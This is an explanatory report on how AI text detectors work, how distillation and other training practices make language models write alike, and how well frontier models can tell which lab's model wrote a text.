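# AI text detection when language models are distilled from one another and new models keep appearing

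## What does an AI text detector do, and what is distillation?

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a human or a language model wrote a given text. Teachers use detectors to check essays, and editors use them to check submissions. The detector usually receives only the text, without drafts, keystroke records, or any prompt that may have been given to a chatbot. It returns a score, and a person has to decide how high the score must be before they accuse the writer of using a language model.

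Detection is possible because of how language models produce text. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), an explainer from the detection company Pangram, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I'm going to take my dog for a", where "walk" and "run" get high probabilities and "harbinger" gets almost none. A 750-word essay takes roughly a thousand of these picks. The same training shapes every pick, so a model's habits add up over a page even when no single word looks odd.

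### Three ways to build a detector

A trained detector learns from labelled examples of human and AI text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one of the simplest possible versions. They took RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that turns a text into a list of numbers, and added a single layer that converts the list into one number between 0 and 1. They then trained the whole network to output a number near 1 for the AI texts in the training set and near 0 for the human ones. On four public benchmarks, this detector roughly matched or beat more elaborate designs, as long as the test texts resembled the training texts. Pangram's commercial detector is also a trained detector. According to Aerts, the company generates an AI text to match the length, tone and topic of each human text in its collection, so the classifier has little but style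 to tell them apart.

A zero-shot statistical detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each token was. The simplest score is the average log-probability,

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token $x_i$ after everything before it. If "walk" has a probability of one half, it adds about −0.7 to the sum. "Harbinger", at one in a million, adds −13.8. AI text tends to score closer to zero than human text, because models mostly pick tokens that other models would also rate as likely.

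The raw score can mislabel human text as AI and AI text as human. Aerts notes that detectors of this type have labelled the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, because it appeared thousands of times in language models' training data and every next word is unsurprising to them. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite error. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, its answer will be surprising to any model that isn't given the request. The paper's detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the text's surprisingness to one model by a baseline, which is how surprising a second, closely related model's predictions are to the first on the same text. Low ratios indicate AI. GPT-4's capybara paragraph was more surprising than the average human text, but its ratio was 0.73, well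 below the cutoff of 0.901.

A prompted detector is a general language model that is asked whether AI wrote a text. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta used Claude this way after readers accused a prize-winning author of using AI, and was widely mocked for it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and uses a more careful prompt. The model first lists observations with quotations from the text, then gives its reasoning, and only then estimates the share that AI produced, from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as AI. On one of the paper's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy was more than ten points higher when the observations came before the verdict. Researchers long dismissed prompting, with reason, since GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% at telling AI prose from human prose, barely better than chance.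 The best models of late 2026 do about as well as trained detectors.

Watermarking is a different method, in which a model's maker adds a hidden statistical signal to everything the model writes. It works only if the maker cooperates.

### Counting the errors

A detector labels a text AI if its score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels AI. Recall is the share of AI texts that it labels AI, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, sometimes steeply. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures for Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot statistical detector, on a large benchmark called RAID. The detector labelled 47.3% of human texts AI at a threshold of 0.25, and 1.7% of the same texts at 0.95. A false positive rate and a recall figure are therefore of little use unless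 they are reported together, at the same threshold.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A detector can also do worse than guessing. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector had an AUROC of 0.292 on passages in Kazakh and flagged 81.4% of the human passages.

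A high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable detection. Suppose we test a detector on 10,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. Every AI text scores between 0.6 and 0.9, while 9,800 of the human texts score below 0.4 and the other 200, perhaps stiff legal boilerplate, score above 0.95. The AUROC is 0.98 because each AI text outscores 98% of the human texts, but any threshold low enough to flag an AI text also flags those 200 human texts.

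| Threshold | Human texts labelled AI | Human texts labelled human | AI texts labelled AI | AI texts labelled human | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 9,800 | 1,000 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

A university that will accept one false accusation per thousand honest essays has to use the second row, where the detector catches no AI-written essays. For any detector, false positive rates below 0.1% cover a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so that part of the curve can contribute at most 0.001 to the area under it. A detector could have zero recall there and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

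Real detectors can perform much like the invented one. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on one benchmark and tested it on another, made up of academic writing. The AUROC was a respectable 0.920, but recall at a false positive rate of 1% was only 4.2%. They identify the boilerplate problem, in which a trained detector can give near-certain AI scores to human texts when the kind of writing is unfamiliar. Hans and colleagues likewise found that AUROC often has no correlation with recall once the false positive rate drops below 1%, and they tested their own detector at 0.01%. Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. Aerts calls 98% accuracy "egregiously bad" because it means a wrong verdict on one document in fifty.

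### When a person and a model both wrote it

People and models often produce a text together. A person may write a draft that a model polishes, or a model may supply the plot for a story that a person writes. Desai and colleagues therefore judge ideas and prose separately, which gives four combinations of human and AI. They count any human text that a model has edited as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's detector labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions differ, the two can classify the same document differently without either being wrong.

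*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) expresses this choice as the minimum share of AI tokens that makes a document an AI document. If a model wrote 40% of an essay, the essay is AI text with the minimum at 30% and human text with the minimum at 50%. How good a detector looks depends on the definition. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars at a false positive rate of 1%. The two caught 91.2% and 93.5% of the texts that a model had written from scratch, but only 30.8% and 15.1% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. The low rates on rewritten texts are a serious failure if rewriting counts as AI authorship, but if it counts as proofreading, the detectors were mostly right about those texts.

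### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues used large models to generate training data for small ones, and its best-known form to 2015, when Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. The 2015 version was for image and speech recognition. Today the word commonly covers the simpler practice of prompting one model for text and then training a different model on it, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

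The dog sentence shows what separates the two versions. Suppose the teacher gives "walk" a probability of 0.7 and "run" 0.2. A student that trains on token probabilities gets both numbers, and the small ones for every other word. A student that trains on written answers gets only the word that came up, probably "walk". Leaving out a smoothing setting, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training on probabilities tries to make small as

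$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p_\theta$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. If only the teacher's text is available, $q$ puts all its probability on the token that the teacher produced. Each term in the sum then becomes $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

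That last expression is the zero-shot detector's likelihood score with the sign reversed and without the averaging. Training on a teacher's answers raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's wording. The student then produces more of that wording, so it can acquire the teacher's style along with its skill.

Which method a developer can use usually depends on who owns the teacher. A lab can use either method on its own models because it has full access to them. Google, for example, distils its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and this is uncontroversial. A rival normally sees only the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the makers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 don't give outsiders the internal probabilities needed for the other method.

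Distilling a rival's model can lead to disputes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the list to six firms in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Anthropic said the campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. The agencies say DeepSeek also targeted creative and occupational writing, which bears more directly on prose style. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and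 Li, 2026).

Both sides have an obvious stake. Toner considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong, but she told the senators that public information does not show how much they gain from it. Account records can show what somebody asked Claude, but not how much of the answer ended up in a finished model. Whether the copying was licensed doesn't matter for detection, because a lab's own budget model and a competitor's copy may both write like the teacher.

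### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A detector classifies a text as written by a human or by an AI. Attribution means naming the lab or model that wrote an AI text, and it has dozens of possible answers. Desai and colleagues give attribution its own prompt and score the lab and the exact model separately, since a guess can get the lab right and the version wrong.

Finding out whether a model was distilled, and from which teacher, requires examining the model rather than a text. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how probable each answer is under the suspected student. That measurement alone is unreliable, because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict. They therefore subtract the same measurement for an earlier version of the student and look for the teacher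 whose answers gained the most. In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, this corrected score identified the right one every time, while the uncorrected score was right 29% of the time for one teacher and never for two others. The tests covered only the simplest case, a single teacher in the last stage of training, and the method needs the suspected model's token probabilities.

Suppose a student model trained on Claude's answers writes an op-ed, and a detector labels it "AI, by Claude". The detector is right that an AI wrote the op-ed but wrong about which one. The label is at best a hint that the model was distilled from Claude, since Desai and colleagues found that prompted detectors also name a famous lab when they don't recognise the real source.

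A detector has to cover every model at once, though its task looks like the easiest of the three. Desai and colleagues tested 72 leading models from 13 labs, released between July 2024 and November 2026. That is two or three a month, not counting lesser-known models, and some probably learned from others on the list. A trained detector has learned only from text by models that existed when its makers collected the training data. Aerts expects new models to resemble their predecessors closely enough for that training to be enough, though she writes for a company that sells a detector. If a new model's text scores low instead, lowering the threshold to catch it leads to more false accusations against human writers, because the same threshold applies to them.

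## Why do different language models write alike?

Language models from different labs write alike partly because the labs train on much of the same web text and reward their models for similar things. Some of the web pages they now collect were also written by earlier models. Distillation is another cause, and the easiest to follow step by step because it comes down to arithmetic on token probabilities.

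### How a student picks up a habit

The first word of an answer is one stylistic choice a model makes. Suppose a student model asked for advice opens with "You" 70% of the time, "Here" 25% and "Certainly" 5%, while its teacher opens with "Certainly" 60% of the time, "Here" 30% and "You" 10%. (A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.) A developer then fine-tunes the student on 1,000 of the teacher's answers.

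Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy, which for the first word is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of the teacher's answers that open with word $k$, and $p_k$ is the student's probability for that word. The loss starts at 2.25 and reaches its minimum of 0.90 only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's shares. For a choice this frequent, a thousand written answers give a good estimate of the teacher's probabilities, even though the developer never sees them.

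The student computes a score $z_k$ for each word and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

Training moves each score against its slope, so a word's score rises if the teacher uses the word more than the student does. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the score for "Certainly" by 0.55 and the score for "Here" by 0.05, and it lowers the score for "You" by 0.60. Repeating the calculation gives these probabilities:

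| Opening word | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 5% | 12% | 22% | 49% | 58% | 60% |
| Here | 25% | 36% | 39% | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| You | 70% | 52% | 39% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Loss | 2.25 | 1.65 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In a real network, the same weights compute the scores for every prompt, so training on one answer also changes how the model opens its answers to other questions. Training also reinforces habits far more often than facts. The 1,000 answers raise the score of "Certainly" 600 times, while a particular point of tax law may come up once.

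This is probably why style transfers so quickly. Rawat and colleagues, whose method for identifying a model's teacher is described in the previous section, saved a copy of a small Qwen model after every 16 training examples. After 32 examples, they could correctly identify each of the three teachers they had used. The first 16 examples had changed nothing because training started with a step size close to zero.

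### Experiments with a known teacher

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models inherit their writing style from another model's output. The researchers trained a classifier to name the model that wrote a text, and used its accuracy to measure how differently the models write. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Both were base models, which have learned to continue web text but have not been trained as assistants. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

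They also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for two different models with the same teacher. In these experiments, the choice of teacher affected how easy the models were to distinguish more than the choice of base model did. A little of each model's own style did survive in the first experiment, since 59.8% is still better than chance.

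The habits that distinguish one model from another are mostly ordinary word choices. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models from 2024 (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text, and accuracy on the original texts was 97.1%. Accuracy was 88.9% after they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings and bullet points, and about 50% when they kept only the first token. Guessing would give 20%. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", while Claude often opened with phrases like "based on the text". Some of the signal doesn't depend on exact wording, because accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the texts.

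Rawat and colleagues worked in the other direction, from a finished student back to its teacher. Their corrected score for a candidate teacher's answer is

$$f = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{earlier}}(y_t)\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and "earlier" refers to an earlier version of the student. (Each probability also depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens.) The table above shows why the subtraction matters. After two steps the student still opens with "You" more often than with "Certainly", so its raw probabilities favour some other teacher that says "You". But "Certainly" has more than quadrupled from its starting point, and "You" has nearly halved.

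For the controlled tests, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers to two sets of maths and reasoning questions, using about 1,000 answers each time. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved at maths. The method made no errors in these tests, even when the test questions were about programming and the training questions were not. Comparing the texts directly worked much less well. Measuring shared word sequences identified the teacher of every student taught by Llama, a third of those taught by Qwen, and none of those taught by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. An inherited habit can therefore be hard to see in a model's text, which is usually all a detector has, even when it is obvious in the model's probabilities.

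The method also worked on seven publicly available students of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, picking R1 out of ten candidates every time. But R1 reasons at length before each answer, averaging about 5,100 words of reasoning on one question set, against 284 words for the final answer. When Rawat and colleagues scored only the final answers, their accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Readers mostly see final answers, so the 100% result is weaker evidence about essays and emails than it suggests.

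The same paper counts some visible markers in 200 answers from each of three teachers. Llama 3.3 70B used headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" in all 200, about seven times per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. Students could copy these habits, but nobody counted how many did. A developer can suppress these markers with a prompt template that dictates the layout of the answers. When the researchers collected Llama's answers with such a template, they identified Llama as the teacher for only half of the students.

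OpenAI's o1 uses unusually many characters from outside the basic keyboard set, such as typographic bullets. Four student models that learned from o1 all assigned a higher probability to its original text than to the same text with those characters replaced by plain-text codes. The gap was larger in all four than in any of the nine comparison models.

### How similar are they really?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity between models, gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per model to each. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of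 answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some overlaps between models were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time called time a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.1 is the wrong baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains.

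Neither team has a human comparison, so nobody knows whether people would converge less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river metaphor may not indicate anything either, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

Another result from the same reply matters more for AI detection. Two answers by the same model to different requests, which share a style but no topic, had an embedding similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for answers by two different models. The embeddings therefore hardly register style. *Artificial Hivemind* is evidence that models have similar ideas when they answer the same question, but only its verbatim examples are direct evidence that they write similar prose.

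*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) counted features of wording in text from several model families and from human writers, in genres from academic prose to conversation. Every model used longer words than people did in every genre. Except for Qwen models writing fiction, they also all used more nouns made from verbs and adjectives ("implementation" for "implement") and more clauses built on "-ing" verbs.

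### The stylometric footprint

Stylometry compares writers by counting features of this kind. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested whether a few such counts separate AI text from human text, regardless of which model wrote it. They used about 5,000 human texts from five sources: Wikipedia, WikiHow, arXiv abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. For each source, they had eight open models write about 1,000 texts each, using two models from each of the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families.

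The researchers reduced each text to 14 numbers. Six describe words and length: lexical diversity, the share of content words, the share of long words, word count, sentence count, and average sentence length. Three are the percentages of vowels, consonants, and punctuation marks. The other five are the maximum depth of grammatical nesting, two readability scores, and two measures of how evenly vocabulary is spread through the text, entropy and burstiness.

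Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8. Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is word $w$'s share of the text. The cat sentence scores 1.92 bits, and four different words used once each would score exactly 2. Texts that keep returning to the same few words score low on both measures.

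The classifier was logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 14 features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It can't learn particular phrases or word order, but it correctly labelled 91.7% of held-out texts when the data included all models and sources, and between 92.6% and 95.8% when the data came from one source at a time. The AI texts averaged two standard deviations above the human texts in lexical diversity and one above in entropy. Those two features also mattered most consistently when the researchers scrambled one feature at a time, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy fell.

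Long texts repeat more words, so text length alone could have produced this result. To check, Shan and colleagues removed the two features that record length, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also sorted the texts into four length bands, and lexical diversity was the most useful feature in every band.

They also trained a separate classifier for each model, on that model's texts and the human ones:

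| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 99.1% | 72B | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 98.2% | 27B | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 97.8% | 70B | 95.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 98.8% | 120B | 79.5% |

GPT-OSS 120B is the clear exception. Lexical diversity was the best feature overall, but scrambling it made no difference to this model's classifier, which relied on burstiness, entropy and text length. Yet the smaller GPT-OSS model was one of the easiest to recognise, so whatever training the two share did not give their text the same detectable traits.

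The larger model was harder to recognise from these counts in all four families, though the gap for Gemma is negligible. More capable models might therefore be harder to recognise. The scores of two closed models in a smaller test seem to support this, with 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. But the smaller tests may simply be harder. Llama 8B scored 97.8% in the main experiment but only 80.7% at the same setting in a test of randomness settings with 1,000 texts. Whatever caused that difference could also partly explain the closed models' low scores. This doubt doesn't apply to the GPT-OSS result, which comes from the main experiment.

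A text with a low score here can still be detected. EditLens, a trained detector that uses the words themselves, correctly classified 98.7% of a mixed sample of the human and AI texts.

The researchers also had three of the models edit human texts in 31 ways, from fixing the grammar to adding detail, producing about 273,000 edited versions. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. On the 14 features, edited texts were easy to tell from fully AI-written ones (an AUROC of 0.98) but much harder to tell from human ones (0.80). The paper also reports that editing sharply reduced the share of content words, but its breakdown by type of edit shows that share rising in seven of eight categories, so that finding needs checking.

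### Causes other than distillation

The footprint study shows that models share habits, but it can't show where those habits come from. One obvious candidate is training data, because models from different companies learn from the same large collections, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models' answers converge during pretraining. They found similar answers as soon as a model had been through its first round of training on instructions. In controlled experiments, the fine-tuning data could reveal and strengthen the convergence but couldn't create it. They could also get similar answers from base models by prompting alone.

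That result can be reconciled with the experiment in which ChatGPT's dialogues made Llama and Gemma write alike, because Fortier and colleagues measured whether answers mean the same thing, while Sun and colleagues measured whether a classifier can tell which model wrote them. Two models can give the same answer in different words. The classifier's results on models without the extra training on ChatGPT's dialogues fit this explanation. It identified the right one of four base models 87.3% of the time, and the right one of the four matching assistants 96.3% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that each lab's later training makes its model's wording more distinctive, an effect that training on a shared teacher's answers can undo.

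Preference training may also make models write alike. A lab pays people to compare answers, trains a reward model to predict which answer they'll prefer, and then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards. If raters at several labs like the same tone, the labs' chatbots should all become more likely to use it.

The reward model can narrow the range further. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Training a chatbot on those scores could push it towards one of several answers that people like about equally, though they didn't train one to check.

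Recent models also share a dense, clipped style that is hard to attribute to human raters, who tend to reward longer answers. Clark, Martin and Mahowald studied this style in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), using chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All nine used rare word combinations more often than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". Most also strung more nouns together, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator", and placed grammatically related words farther apart.

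To check whether the subject matter had forced these choices, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the features became rarer, so plainer wording had been available. The older Llama models' sentences changed very little, which suggests that the drop wasn't just due to machine translation's tendency to make text plainer.

In the open Olmo models, the density increased from the base model to the chat assistant, and again to the reasoning model, so it came mostly from training after the base stage. Clark and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a program checks the answer and the writing doesn't have to please a reader. If longer outputs are also penalized, training favors short constructions.

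In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct version, and the difference was often an optional "that". With no penalty for length, some training runs ended up always using the short version and others never did. With any length penalty, and no constraint keeping the model close to its original behaviour, it dropped "that" more than 98% of the time. It also dropped "that" in constructions it hadn't been trained on, although only one of four unrelated constructions shifted.

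The experiment used a toy task and a very small model, but every penalised run produced the same habit with no teacher model to copy. Two labs that both penalise length could get the same clipped prose without seeing each other's outputs. Labs can also reverse the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

The last possible cause is AI text on the web. Once a model's answers are on public pages, later models may train on them, using the same computation as in deliberate distillation.

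AI-style wording has reached published writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tracks words whose use has changed since 2018. The verb *sisahada* ("to suggest") appeared in 22% of real abstracts from 2026, and in 41% of those that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for 100 of the same titles. But the word for "structural" rose from 2% of real abstracts in 2019 to 15% in 2026, and the models in the study used it in only 2% to 6% of theirs, so models don't explain every change. The study doesn't test whether later models learn from these abstracts, and Jiang and colleagues mention contamination with AI text only as a possible cause.

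### Can anyone separate distillation from the rest?

Laboratory experiments with known teachers show that distillation is enough to make two models write alike. The length-penalty experiment shows that at least one shared habit can arise without distillation. These experiments don't measure how much of the resemblance between released models is due to each cause.

Resemblance alone doesn't show which of two models learned from the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on text from five models and then gave it text by a sixth, so that it had to pick the closest match. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which could mean that Grok learned from ChatGPT. But when Microsoft's Phi-4 was one of the options, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. ChatGPT can't have learned from Phi-4, because the version tested, GPT-4o, came out months before it.

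Comparing a model with its own earlier version can indicate which model learned from which, and Rawat and colleagues tried this on three models with undisclosed training data. The strongest case is QwQ-32B, which came out as a preview in November 2024 and in final form in March 2025. R1 was released between the two, in January. From the preview to the final version, the probability QwQ assigned to R1's answers rose more than it did for any other candidate teacher. For R1 itself, the leading candidates were o1 and the QwQ preview. For GPT-OSS they were R1 and the QwQ preview, but the only older OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and the researchers consider that result highly uncertain. They call all three results preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

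The method is also better at choosing between possible teachers than at deciding whether a model had a teacher at all. In the controlled tests, a stricter yes-or-no version identified all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven. Even a clear positive could come from web data instead of direct distillation. If people had posted enough of R1's answers online before the Qwen team collected its final training data, QwQ-32B could have learned R1's habits from those posts, and its probabilities would have shifted in much the same way.

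## Can anyone still tell which lab's model wrote a text?

The best prompted detectors of late 2026 can tell Claude, GPT and Gemini apart almost without error. They do much worse with models from other labs, and they attribute some of the newest ones to the wrong lab nearly every time. Most of the evidence comes from an experiment by Desai and colleagues, who used five frontier models as detectors, showing them one text at a time and asking which lab and model had written it. The detectors had no web access or list of candidates.

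### The experiment

The texts came from 34 models made by 11 labs. The oldest was Qwen2.5 72B, from September 2024, and the newest was MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from October 2026. Each model received the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and op-eds. Each news prompt gave the topic and length of a real article from October 2026, and each op-ed prompt gave the topic and the question at issue. A few models refused a few prompts, which left 2,542 texts in English. The median story was about 2,000 words long, and the median article and op-ed were each roughly half that.

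This test is harder than Sun and colleagues', in which the classifier only had to choose among five models whose text it had been trained on. Here a detector has to recognize each lab's prose from whatever text was in its training data.

Desai and colleagues scored each answer at three levels: the lab, the product line (Claude Opus, for example), and the exact model.

| Detector | Right lab, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts by the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Right product line | Exact model |
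|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on the 973 texts from the three big labs. Both mistakes were on texts by Claude Opus 5.5 that were only a little over 500 words long.

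Claude models' good results here don't seem to come from recognising their own writing. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 97.7% of OpenAI's texts and 99.7% of Google's, but for only 83.8% of the texts it had written itself. Google's Argon was also slightly worse on Google's texts than on those of the other two labs.

A model that is good at detecting AI text can still be bad at identifying which lab's model wrote it. GPT-6.1 Sol is among the best models at telling AI text from human text, but in this test it attributed nearly every text to OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never named Google and correctly identified none of the texts from its own lab.

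No detector in the test could reliably name the exact version of a recent model. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab. This makes sense because a model's training data can't contain much discussion of models released just before it or afterwards.

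### What gives a lab away

Each detector also had to list its observations, with quotations, and identify which ones determined its answer. Desai and colleagues grouped these observations into recurring cues and kept the ones that a detector cited much more often for one lab than for any other. The results from Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed.

GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms. In news articles, it points out gaps in the evidence where other models would invent a detail. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humor, and tends to write understated endings. Gemini overuses adjectives and stock phrases, and it invents named sources and quotations for its news articles.

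Models also differ in smaller ways, such as punctuation. GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the last item in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks in the same text. In one example, Fable 5.2 correctly traced a story about two brothers adrift in the Gulf to Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote that the stylistic habits could have fitted several models, but the mixed apostrophes and trailing spaces were much more specific to Gemini.

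A word processor that straightens or curls every quotation mark would remove one of those clues, even if nobody was trying to hide anything. The researchers gave the detectors the models' raw output, so real documents, which people paste and reformat, may be harder to attribute.

### How far to trust the name

Fable 5.2 attributed 99.8% of the big labs' texts to the right lab, but it was often wrong when it named Anthropic or OpenAI. The 99.8% figure measures recall, the share of a lab's texts that the detector attributes to that lab. How far to trust an answer depends on precision, the share of the texts attributed to a lab that its models really wrote. Fable 5.2's precision was 51% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI.

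The approximate counts below follow from the percentages that Desai and colleagues report.

| Fable 5.2's answer | Texts given this answer | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 580 | 297 | 285 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 770 | 300 | 470 | 39% |
| One of the eight smaller names | 700 | 550 | 145 | 79% |

The first row contains nearly all of Claude's texts and almost as many texts by other labs' models. Fable 5.2 attributed most of the texts from MiniMax and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Anthropic or OpenAI. It did the same with about half of those from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the Chinese lab behind the GLM models, and over a third of Moonshot's. When it named one of the less famous labs, it was right 79% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Argon named Anthropic and OpenAI even more often.

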